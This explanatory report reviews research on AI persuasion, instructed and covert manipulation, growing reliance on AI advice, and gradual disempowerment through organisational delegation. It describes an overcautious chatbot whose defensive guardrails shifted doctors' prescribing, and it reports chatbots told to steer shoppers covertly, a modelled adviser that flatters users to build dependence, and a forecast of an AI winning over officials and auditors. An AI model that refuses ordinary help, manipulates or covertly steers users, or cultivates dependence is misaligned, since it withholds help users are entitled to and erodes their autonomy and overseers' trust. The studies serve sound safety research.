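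Conversations that changed opinions more did not reliably produce more signatures. The correlation between the two effects, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither was significantly different from zero. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies.

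Opinions moved mainly among participants who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already supported it. A chatbot could therefore be good at getting supporters to sign without being good at winning over opponents, or the reverse.

This weakens any inference from attitude studies to behaviour. An AI that shifts ratings more than debaters do, or more than another model does, might not be better at changing votes or purchases. A campaign that chose its chatbot by the attitude results could end up with the one that mobilises the fewest supporters. The claim-counting explanation is also about opinions, and Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that it holds for signatures.

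However, the near-zero correlation is weak evidence that no link exists. With 15 data points, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.5 and 0.5, and with eight points the range is wider. The eight strategies also raised signing by fairly similar amounts, which left little variation for attitudes to predict. The later donation experiment avoided this problem by directly comparing the effects of AI and people on behaviour, and AI again had the larger effect.

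Shopping resembles everyday use of an assistant because people already have a choice to make. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly designated a fifth of the titles as sponsored. When a search engine ranked those titles near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, hardly more than the 20% expected by chance. When a chatbot had instructions to promote them, 61.2% did. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered this to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot had instructions to promote the titles and hide its intent, 40.7% chose one, and only about 15% of participants noticed any steering.

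The participants cared little about what they chose. About two-thirds took a dollar when offered it in place of the book, regardless of how they had shopped. People are easy to steer between two novels they value so little, so the result is weak evidence about how they would choose a mortgage.

### Manipulation and its effects

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind, measured separately how often a model manipulates and how well manipulation works. Gemini 3 Pro talked to people in Britain, the United States and India about public policy, investments or food supplements. In some conversations, the researchers told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. In others, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. A third group of participants read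 one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model. The study had 10,101 participants in all.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when it was told to manipulate, and 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Both versions changed more minds and won more petition signatures than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with smaller changes of mind, and disparaging a group of people with larger ones, though these correlations don't show cause.

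Instructing the model to manipulate gave it an advantage on one of four measures for investments and on two for supplements. On supplements, the model without those instructions strengthened people's existing beliefs less than the cards did. Results in India differed from those in Britain and America on most measures. A test on one topic in one country therefore does not reliably predict a model's influence on other topics or in other countries.

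Forecasts about AI systems therefore cannot use the number of manipulative messages as a measure of influence, because an honest model could be very persuasive and manipulation can fail. The 8.8% is also an imperfect measure of the model's tendency to manipulate. Nobody told it to manipulate in those conversations, but the researchers had given it a side to argue for and a reason to hide that side.

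### Outside the experiment

All these participants had agreed to take part, and most had a reason to stay to the end, whereas a voter can delete an unwanted text message. Hackenburg and colleagues think 14 minutes of sustained attention is hard to get outside a paid survey. The human persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and AI might not have the same advantage over a friend or a family doctor. Speech could favour human persuaders more than text does, although the researchers cite studies in which video added little to political messages.

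The effects also fade. In September 2026 the same team questioned 2,782 of the participants in the policy experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift four and a half months later. An effect that fades over months could still decide a vote held the following week. It matters much less for lasting control over what people think, unless the conversations are repeated, and the team says the effect of repetition is an open question. The next section covers people who consult the same assistant every day, whose situation is different.

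Reach limits mass persuasion at least as much as skill does. The average shift in a population is roughly the share of people reached multiplied by the effect on each of them. If a campaign gets 1% of voters to have a conversation that moves them by 12.9 points, the average across all voters shifts by 0.13 points. A crude message that reaches 30% of voters and moves them by one point shifts the average by 0.3 points. Chen and colleagues' comparison of chatbots with advertising also needs to be adjusted for reach. Their chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition by 20 points, while a campaign video raised it by 14. The video lasted a minute at most, while the conversation typically took seven turns, and a campaign can show a video that short to far more people.

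This bottleneck limits an outside campaigner much more than the companies behind popular assistants. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week without being paid to, and some of them discuss politics. If such an assistant leaned consistently to one side, even a small effect per conversation could add up across its users.

The experiments also exposed each participant to only one persuader arguing one side, whereas in an election the other side responds and may well use the same model. Two equally persuasive chatbots could largely cancel each other out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the models could still tilt such a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The influence would then belong to the people who run those companies.

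### Two campaigns that used ChatGPT

In covert propaganda campaigns, people use AI for persuasion and have to find their own audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign, both directed by people, whose accounts the company had banned. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and in some of those reports they took credit for events they had not caused, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They also ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who employed them. Much of what the centre published seems to have been the staff's own research, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

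The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. They also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. Typical posts from an earlier campaign that OpenAI (2025) described got 150–350 views and no likes.

The story that spread furthest relied on impersonation, an old trick. The Russian operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. After a Polish report about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's professed supporters from entering the country.

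Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, had described the difficulty two years earlier in an interview reported by Michigan Public (2024). He said AI helps propagandists produce more material and translate it, but they still struggle to get it in front of people in a credible way. The Iranian articles are a partial exception. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had made the writing authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which would have been much harder for such an operation a few years ago. Better writing can therefore help propaganda get some distribution when an editor decides what to run. But at least one of the articles appeared in a community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can post without an editor's approval.

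The campaigns are good evidence that easily produced AI text does not attract an audience on its own. They are weaker evidence against the experiments' findings, because a comment under a post is very different from a 14-minute conversation in which the AI answers each objection. OpenAI can report only the campaigns it detects among its own users, and a more successful one might be better hidden or run on another company's model. Likes and views also measure attention, not whether anyone changed their mind. Campaigns that hold long private conversations with voters would test the findings more directly, and Hackenburg and colleagues note reports that some have begun to do so.

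### Persuaders with instructions

In all of these experiments, researchers chose what the models would promote, whether a policy, a petition or a book, and the models generally complied. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbots carried out the task in every conversation. In the second, the researchers noted one refusal, in which Claude discussed both sides. This suggests that people with bad aims can easily use these models to persuade others, but it isn't evidence that the models have aims of their own.

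The results therefore support the condition that AI systems can obtain influence, but provide little evidence about whether that influence would serve ends people reject. Even the evidence on obtaining influence fits the takeover forecast only loosely, because Agent-5 in *AI 2027* wins over senior officials, and these studies did not test persuasion on officials with staff to check the facts or on safety auditors whose job is to distrust the model. Auditors might resist far better than survey participants do, but they would also be reading long, fluent answers full of claims, and AI did best in that kind of exchange.

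In the shopping experiment, which is more directly relevant, most customers failed to notice steering that researchers had deliberately added. If a slant came from a flaw in training instead, an investigator would have no instruction to find. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which chatbots shaped people's political attitudes without being instructed to.

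## Growing reliance on AI advice

The effects of a single persuasive conversation mostly fade within months, but an assistant that someone consults every day can influence them without arguing for anything. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives the example of a driver who starts asking an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking. A year later, the driver still wants to get to the same places but lets the assistant decide every turn and could not work out the route alone.

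An old AI safety proposal, called boxing, is to make a powerful system safe by only letting it answer questions. People would still make every decision and could ignore any answer. Oberman objects that even if people can ignore any single answer, the share of answers they follow can keep rising.

### Whether people follow the advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has run the largest trial of what people do with personal advice from a chatbot (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). In the trial, 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

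The control group's figure is high because its participants also received advice from the chatbot, about hobbies. The 16-point gap is therefore a difference between two kinds of AI advice. No group received advice from a person, so the trial can't show whether people follow a chatbot more readily than a friend or a doctor. The figures are also self-reported, and some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

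More than 60% of participants followed the chatbot's advice even when a grading program rated the stakes as high or very high. Among those who called their problem very severe, 62% followed it, the lowest rate for any severity level. Giving the chatbot personal information about the participant raised the overall rate from 73.6% to 77.7%.

The advice did not measurably improve people's well-being. Immediately after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, and at the follow-up the two groups no longer differed. People who followed the advice reported greater well-being, but so did people who followed advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something are more likely both to take advice and to feel better. Three weeks is too short to see the benefits of a career change. Luettgau and colleagues found harmful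 advice in 0.09% of the chatbot's messages, and a filter replaced those messages before participants saw them.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15–20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Participants felt a little closer to the chatbot with each session. Their reported willingness to take its advice also rose slightly, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation per session. In two of the three groups, participants became less comfortable asking other people for advice. The third group, whose chatbot drew on a questionnaire they had filled in beforehand, showed no such decline.

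All three groups used a chatbot, so the trial had no comparison group that went without one for the five days. Some of the change could have come from participants answering the same questions repeatedly. Still, the direction of the change is consistent with Oberman's account, and five days is very short compared with how long people use these products.

Advice can also affect people who never asked for it. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a healthcare experiment in which researchers gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot. The patients' doctors then prescribed less, especially those who had prescribed most before. Patients with access were less satisfied and less inclined to follow medical advice, although their doctors found them easier to communicate with. The paper attributes the direction of these changes to defensive guardrails that developers had built into the chatbot's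 training. Prescribing less may have been an improvement if the doctors had been overprescribing. But a developer's caution about giving medical advice had influenced treatment decisions, and a health system might have wanted a different result.

### How reliance builds up

Oberman describes growing reliance with one equation. Let e be the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it). After each round of advice,

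e(next) = (1 − d)e + h(1 − e)

where h is how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance and d is how fast reliance fades. The first term is the old reliance that remains after some of it has faded. The second is new reliance, and it shrinks as e rises because less independent behaviour is left to win over.

If h = 0.1 and d = 0.05, a person who starts out ignoring the adviser has e = 0.10 after one round, 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.185 after two, and 0.257 after three. Growth stops when the gain in each round equals the loss, at e = h/(h + d), or 0.667. The person then follows the advice two-thirds of the time.

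With these numbers, reliance passes half its final level in the fifth round. If the adviser then stopped building reliance, it would take about 14 rounds to fall by half. At one round a day, a person could therefore form a habit of relying on the adviser in a week and need two weeks to lose half of it. But nobody has measured h or d for a real assistant, and the ratings in the DeepMind trial can't be converted into a share of behaviour.

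### What an adviser gains from reliance

The adviser in this model is rewarded only for the user's approval and has no goal of gaining power. In each round it can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that makes the user more dependent, for example by flattering them. The second choice lowers approval immediately but can raise it later, because Oberman assumes that people who already defer to an adviser question its answers less and rate them higher.

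In his example, a message that builds reliance costs 0.1 units of approval. Sent at the start, it raises e by 0.01, which adds 0.01 units of approval in every later round. The adviser values each round 5% less than the one before, and reliance does not fade during a session. Suppose the system wipes its memory and the user's reliance returns to zero after 15 rounds. A message in the first round then has 14 rounds in which to pay off:

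0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) = 0.097

This gain is less than the loss of 0.1, so the adviser does best by always giving the helpful answer. In a session of 16 rounds, the gain is 0.102, so building reliance becomes worthwhile. Without a reset, the adviser would build reliance until the user followed about 47% of its advice. If it discounted the future by only 1% a round, it would continue until the user followed about 90%.

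The exact threshold has no practical meaning, because Oberman chose the numbers to keep the example simple. If each message built reliance twice as fast, the threshold would fall to seven rounds. The important result is that the same adviser with the same reward can behave well in short sessions and badly in long ones. A safety test using short conversations could miss the problem. Checking messages one at a time wouldn't find it either, because no single message has much effect.

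Resetting the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance. A fixed cap on reliance limits how much control the person can still lose, but it may leave the incentive in place. Neither measure undoes decisions the person has already made on the adviser's advice.

Two simplifications probably make the model too pessimistic. People in it either obey the advice or do what they would have done anyway, whereas real drivers might infer from a strange turn that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. There is also only one adviser, so an irritated user can't switch to a competitor. But the model also leaves out the possibility that advice changes what people want, and that people lose skills they no longer use, such as map reading, which resetting an assistant's memory wouldn't restore.

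### Reliance in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful reliance in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write the original paper on gradual disempowerment. To protect users' privacy, Claude models graded the conversations and summarised groups of similar ones.

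The researchers graded what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. An assistant can distort beliefs by confirming a user's suspicion that relatives and intelligence agencies are stalking them. It can distort value judgements by declaring a user's partner "toxic" when asked for a verdict. People's actions are at risk when they hand over decisions that depend on their values. For example, some users had Claude write their romantic messages and sent them word for word.

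Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Anthropic says in its summary of the study that the vast majority of interactions showed no meaningful potential. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in personal matters, appearing in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

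Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at Claude's rate of 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. This assumes that Claude's rate applies to the other chatbot. The true rate could be higher on an assistant that people use more for personal matters and less for programming, and models also respond differently to the same request. The 76,000 are conversations rather than people, so someone who returns to the same delusion every day is counted each day.

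Severe cases are so rare that small grading errors can greatly change the estimate. In a validation test, over 95% of the grades fell within one severity level of a human's, but that still allows for many moderate cases being graded as severe. If the grader wrongly marked 0.05% of all conversations as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076% graded severe. The first screening step also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would lower the estimate. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

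Potential for harm also doesn't always lead to harm. Someone who asks Claude whether to leave their partner may already have decided, or may ignore the answer. The researchers therefore searched separately for signs of actual distortion, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. At 100 million conversations a day, those rates would be 48,000 and 18,000 conversations. One group of users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and made comments like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no actual distortion of value judgements.

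They consider these rates lower bounds, because people who regret following advice often don't tell the chatbot. However, a transcript can't show what the person would have believed without Claude. Claude seldom invented a false story. More often, users brought their suspicions, asked for confirmation and built on Claude's agreement. Some of them might have reached the same conclusion alone or with help from an online forum.

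To study changes over time, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise also occurred within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't explain all of it. It roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models but was spread over several months. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. If the models improved and failed less often at simple tasks, fewer people might have left ratings to complain about those failures, which could have increased the share of troubling conversations among those rated.

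Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more approval than average. This fits Oberman's assumption that deference earns approval, though it doesn't establish cause. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program used in training to score answers by how likely people are to prefer them. They had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest did not substantially change the share that were disempowering.

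That result is reassuring about one training signal, but it's also roughly what Oberman's model would predict. A system that is rewarded for each answer separately has no later rounds in which a user's reliance could increase its reward. The incentive to encourage reliance would be stronger if a company trained its assistant on whether people kept using it for months.

### Protests when a favoured model disappears

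People who depend on a system may try to stop its developer from withdrawing it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it after users protested. In February 2026 it retired the model from ChatGPT with about two weeks' notice. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts on X from the #keep4o campaign to save the model. Users wrote about the value they had built up over long use and argued that the newer models were not adequate replacements.

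*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) identifies two main sources of resistance to losing GPT-4o. Some people had built it into their work, and others had formed an emotional bond with it and grieved when it disappeared. When users could no longer choose their model, private complaints turned into protest. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users called GPT-4o a companion or a substitute for a therapist and described its successors as "cold" and "soulless". It also cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead people to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment itself a safety concern.

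The campaign kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. Even if each post Wu collected came from a different person, the posters would have made up less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users. A small, committed group was apparently enough to make a company reverse a decision, at least for a while.

The episode is weaker evidence that people can't withdraw a popular system, because OpenAI eventually did so. Many users also had ordinary consumer complaints. They had paid for a product they liked and lost it with little warning, and people protest even when they have no emotional attachment to the software being discontinued. A system would be harder to withdraw if users had lost the skills to manage without it, or if there were no replacement.

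### When deference is reasonable

Relying on advice is often sensible. Most people are better off deferring to doctors than diagnosing themselves. Sharma and colleagues make the same point about their data, and count deference as disempowerment only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements or actions that conflict with the person's values. Under their definition, a sailor who loses the skill of navigating by the stars after getting GPS has not been disempowered.

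There is some evidence that AI advice deserves trust. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) reports two studies with 210 participants in all. Experts compared chatbots' advice on well-being with the top-voted replies on Reddit, and ranked the chatbots' advice higher overall and on effectiveness and warmth. Popular replies from strangers are a realistic alternative for many people, but they are much easier to beat than advice from a good therapist.

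The potential gains look larger in personal finance. An article from Stanford's Graduate School of Business describes research that simulated savers who followed AI advice. Most of those over 30 built up meaningful savings, and many retired with more than $1 million. Of the real people who wrote the questions put to the AI, about 40% had less than $10,000. The comparison overstates the benefit of AI advice, since real savers follow advice less faithfully than simulated ones. Still, it suggests that many people would gain more by deferring to AI than by trusting their own habits.

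Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and others in which participants seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when its justification was poor. This scepticism can limit AI's influence, but only when people can recognise a bad argument.

There is also a philosophical disagreement about whether good advice can reduce people's power. Oberman measures power by what a person could still secure if the adviser turned against them. Under this definition, an adviser that always recommends what the user would have done anyway still reduces the power of a user who has stopped checking, because that user couldn't resist if the advice changed. Oberman bases this on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree when someone could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. A critic could reply that every airline passenger is powerless by this standard, and that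 passengers sensibly care more about the pilot's record than about this kind of power.

The disagreement matters less in practice when people notice that advice has become worse and can turn to someone else. The ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study suggest that people notice some failures much more easily than others. Conversations in which users had taken actions they regretted got far fewer thumbs up than average, perhaps because an angry reply from a partner or relative had alerted them to the problem. But conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs got more thumbs up than average, and most of those users continued to hold the beliefs.

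## Organisations that hand decisions to AI

A person who relies too much on an AI assistant mostly affects their own life, but a bank, ministry or court that does so also affects staff, customers and citizens who may never have used it. The theory of gradual disempowerment is about what happens to these people's influence when organisations no longer need them.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

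Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, begin by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. They also have leverage because the systems need them. An employer has to pay workers enough to keep them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and has to consider that soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues think the leverage that comes from being needed is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

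Competition threatens this leverage once AI can do the same work better or more cheaply. Imagine two haulage companies that each employ dispatchers and make £10 million a year. If only one hands dispatching to AI agents, it undercuts its rival and makes £12 million, while the rival makes £7 million. If both do, they pass the savings on to customers through lower prices and make £10 million each again. Each company therefore makes more by delegating, whether its rival keeps its dispatchers (£12 million instead of £10 million) or delegates too (£10 million instead of £7 million). Once both have delegated, the dispatchers have lost their jobs and can no longer stop deliveries by walking out.

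Citizens can also lose influence over their governments. If AI takes over most paid work, a government collects less tax from wages and more from the companies that run the AI, so it has less reason to fund voters' schools and hospitals. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Automated police and soldiers would remove the risk that people refuse an order. Laws that AI systems write and apply could become too complex for citizens to challenge. Ideas could also spread through culture without human authors or audiences.

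Norway is one exception to the comparison with oil. It was a stable democracy when it found oil and still is one, so strong institutions can survive a government's new source of income. However, Norway's economy still needed Norwegians' work, while the argument about AI concerns a state that needs neither people's taxes nor their work.

Kulveit and colleagues add that markets and bureaucracies already reward some behaviour that harms people, and that AI may follow those rewards more effectively than human staff do. For example, an AI system that a ministry judges only on cost might refuse benefits to a desperate family for whom a human officer might have bent a rule.

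Losses in one area then speed up losses in others. Companies that profit from AI can use the money to lobby against limits on it. Workers with less income can fund fewer campaigns, and a government that no longer depends on them has less reason to protect their income. The paper gives the example of the tobacco industry, which used its economic power to influence both politics and culture. People normally use one system to correct another, as when a government regulates a market or newspapers expose a minister, but this becomes harder if all of them weaken together. In the worst case, people no longer control enough resources to influence events, or even to survive.

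AI's share of the economy grows because companies that delegate to it take business from companies that don't, even if every manager would have preferred to keep the dispatchers. This doesn't require an AI system that seeks power. The hauliers' agents, for example, only plan routes. Making each agent obedient doesn't solve the problem, because companies want obedient agents when they replace their staff.

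The claim that people's influence depends on their being needed is the most open to dispute. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that votes count only while officials, judges and soldiers enforce the result, and that AI could take these jobs too. The disagreement is about whether elections and property rights would keep working in a state that no longer needed people to run it. The sociological critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects instead that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. Political resistance could also stop the process. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) notes that Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario without giving a probability or timetable.

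### A scale of delegation

"Using AI" can mean anything from correcting a letter to setting a prison sentence. Five levels help to separate the cases:

1. **Tool.** A person makes the decision and uses AI for part of the work.
2. **Approved advice.** AI recommends a decision, and a person with the time and knowledge to reject it decides.
3. **Routine approval.** A person still signs, but rarely examines the recommendation.
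4. **No sign-off.** The system acts, and people can only correct it afterwards.
5. **Irreversible delegation.** Nobody can take the decisions back, because the skills, the staff or the authority to do so have gone.

An organisation chart doesn't show whether a human reviewer assesses an AI agent's recommendations or routinely approves them. The number of recommendations the reviewer rejects also reveals little unless somebody checks how accurate the recommendations were. Suppose an agent assesses 1,000 benefit claims and the reviewer overrules it twice. The reviewer may have caught every error if the agent made only two, but missed at least 48 if it made 50.

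There are reasons to expect human approval of AI decisions to become routine. In a 2026 position paper cited by EconoTimes, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that repeated requests to approve an agent's actions may dull people's attention, and that long periods of automation may erode the skills needed for supervision. An organisation can then go from considering an AI's advice to approving it routinely without anyone deciding to make that change.

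### Companies

*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) is one of the more detailed accounts of how companies delegate work to AI. A working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), partly funded by Google, studied more than 20 companies in healthcare, retail, manufacturing, and finance, insurance and property, interviewing managers, workers and the technical staff who built the systems. The group found that workers were moving from carrying out tasks to supervising them, much as machinists did when computers began to control their milling machines.

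In legal work, the companies used AI to find similar clauses across large collections of documents and to draft standard text. A lawyer reviewed the results and could reject any of them, so AI was somewhere between a tool and an adviser. Epsilon, an insurer given a pseudonym in the study, wanted to go a little further. Its field staff assess the risk of insuring valuable property, and they used to search the manuals and guidelines themselves. Epsilon planned to have AI gather the information and suggest assessments, which the field staff would check for accuracy and relevance. They would have the authority to overrule the system, but whether they would know enough to do so depends on their training. Epsilon hoped the tool would help junior staff who now rely on senior experts, and a junior assessor who has never searched the manuals may not notice what a summary has left out.

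The retailer Tau (also a pseudonym) planned a chatbot to answer shoppers' questions about its products, such as whether a bed would suit a ten-year-old. Nobody approves such a chatbot's replies before they are sent, but a mistake about a bed costs little and the shop can take the bed back. A Canadian case shows that a chatbot's mistake can also bind the company that runs it. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could apply for a reduced fare after his trip, and the airline refused to pay him the difference. In 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered it to pay because the passenger had relied on the chatbot's answer before the airline's staff overruled it. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

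Armstrong and Shah found no consistent effect on the skills that jobs required. Some tools let novices do work that used to take experience, while others required as much expertise as before or more. Employers had a lot of choice in how they used AI, and workers often had some too. After about a year of generous budgets, finance departments began asking for returns, and companies stopped treating high user numbers as proof of success. These findings are some evidence against the idea that competition leaves companies no choice, although the study covers early experiments and only a small part of it deals with agents. Pressure to delegate should grow as agents become cheaper and more reliable.

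### Software development at AI companies

AI companies have handed more of their software work to AI than most organisations have. At OpenAI, as described earlier, agents finish many research tasks without help. An agent takes hundreds of small steps in a project without sign-off, but people choose the tasks and judge the results. Staff can overrule the agents at any point, but the company's customers and the public have much less say.

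The staff's actual control depends on how carefully they read what the agents produce. If agents write more code than people can review, the company has to trust the code or have other agents check it, and approval becomes routine even though the rules have not changed. To detect this, the company could measure the share of agents' work that human reviewers reject and the errors they miss.

An organisation's control also depends on whether it runs all the agents involved. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) contrast three settings in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department. An insurer that runs its own claims agents can change or stop every one of them. On a marketplace shared by several companies, it can stop only its own agents and depends on common rules for the rest. On the open internet, its agents may deal with unknown agents under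 no central authority. If, for example, a supplier's agent and a shop's agent push each other's prices up overnight, either company can withdraw, but it can't control the other's agent. Reid and colleagues also warn that the work of oversight can grow faster than people's ability to intervene.

### Governments, courts and legislatures

The best-documented public cases mostly involve software much simpler than today's AI, but they show what happens when an authority stops checking a system's decisions.

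Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government used a scheme called Robodebt to reclaim welfare payments. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with the income they had reported when claiming. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months appeared to have earned A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those without work. Officials had previously investigated such discrepancies themselves. Under Robodebt, many people received a demand unless they could show that the calculation was wrong, and much of the scheme therefore ran without officials approving the demands.

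From 2017 onwards, a tribunal overturned individual debts issued under Australia's Robodebt scheme, but the department continued to issue new ones. The government claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people. In 2019 it conceded in court that one such debt was unlawful, and it later repaid the money it had collected. A Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". People could overrule the system throughout, and ministers and senior officials were responsible for letting it run. The case is therefore weak evidence that software had gained influence of its own. It is better evidence that a system can run unchanged for years while appeals correct individual decisions.

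American courts have used COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score but not to let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required a written warning about the program's limitations. Judges can therefore reject the score, and a higher court can review the sentence. Judges could still follow the score routinely, and the ruling can't show whether they do. Defendants also have trouble challenging the score because the company keeps the formula secret.

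In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. He had used ChatGPT as a drafting tool, since he chose the subject and the council could have amended the text or repealed it later. But his colleagues voted without knowing that ChatGPT was involved, so for them it was more like an undisclosed adviser. Legislators also vote for texts written by officials and lobbyists, often without reading them closely, so a short ordinance on water meters is weak evidence of how much influence AI has over laws.

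### Decisions that nobody can take back

None of these organisations has reached irreversible delegation, in which people can no longer remove the system. People may still be able to remove a system even when they can't undo its actions. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the American trading firm Knight Capital made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight could not cancel most of the trades, and the loss ended its independence, but its staff were able to switch the program off.

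Organisations are more likely to lose control slowly. The insurer described earlier could still switch off its agents, but it would struggle to find anyone who remembers how to settle a claim. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models this as a threshold. Once an institution's capacity for human judgement falls low enough, rebuilding it costs more than the institution is willing to spend. In the paper's simulations, governments reach the threshold after 15–20 years without safeguards and after 25–35 years with some. These figures follow from the model's assumptions, not from observations of any government, so they illustrate the mechanism but are not evidence of when it would occur.

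### The missing white-collar jobs

Workers who are hard to replace can bargain, so a fall in demand for office staff could be an early sign that they are losing leverage. The most prominent recent estimate is in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) describes RAISE US as a nonprofit with more than $500 million for training and education. The nonprofit's partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

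*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) estimates that the United States would have 33.4 million white-collar jobs if the 2005–2019 trend had continued. It has about 31.9 million, a difference of 1.5 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has gained 4.4 million jobs. Irwin and Brown say that employers never hired the missing workers, rather than laying them off. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average. In the economy as a whole, that share hardly changed.

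The researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole gap. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment had been due to grow about two-thirds of a percentage point more slowly each year after 2019 than before, there would be no gap.

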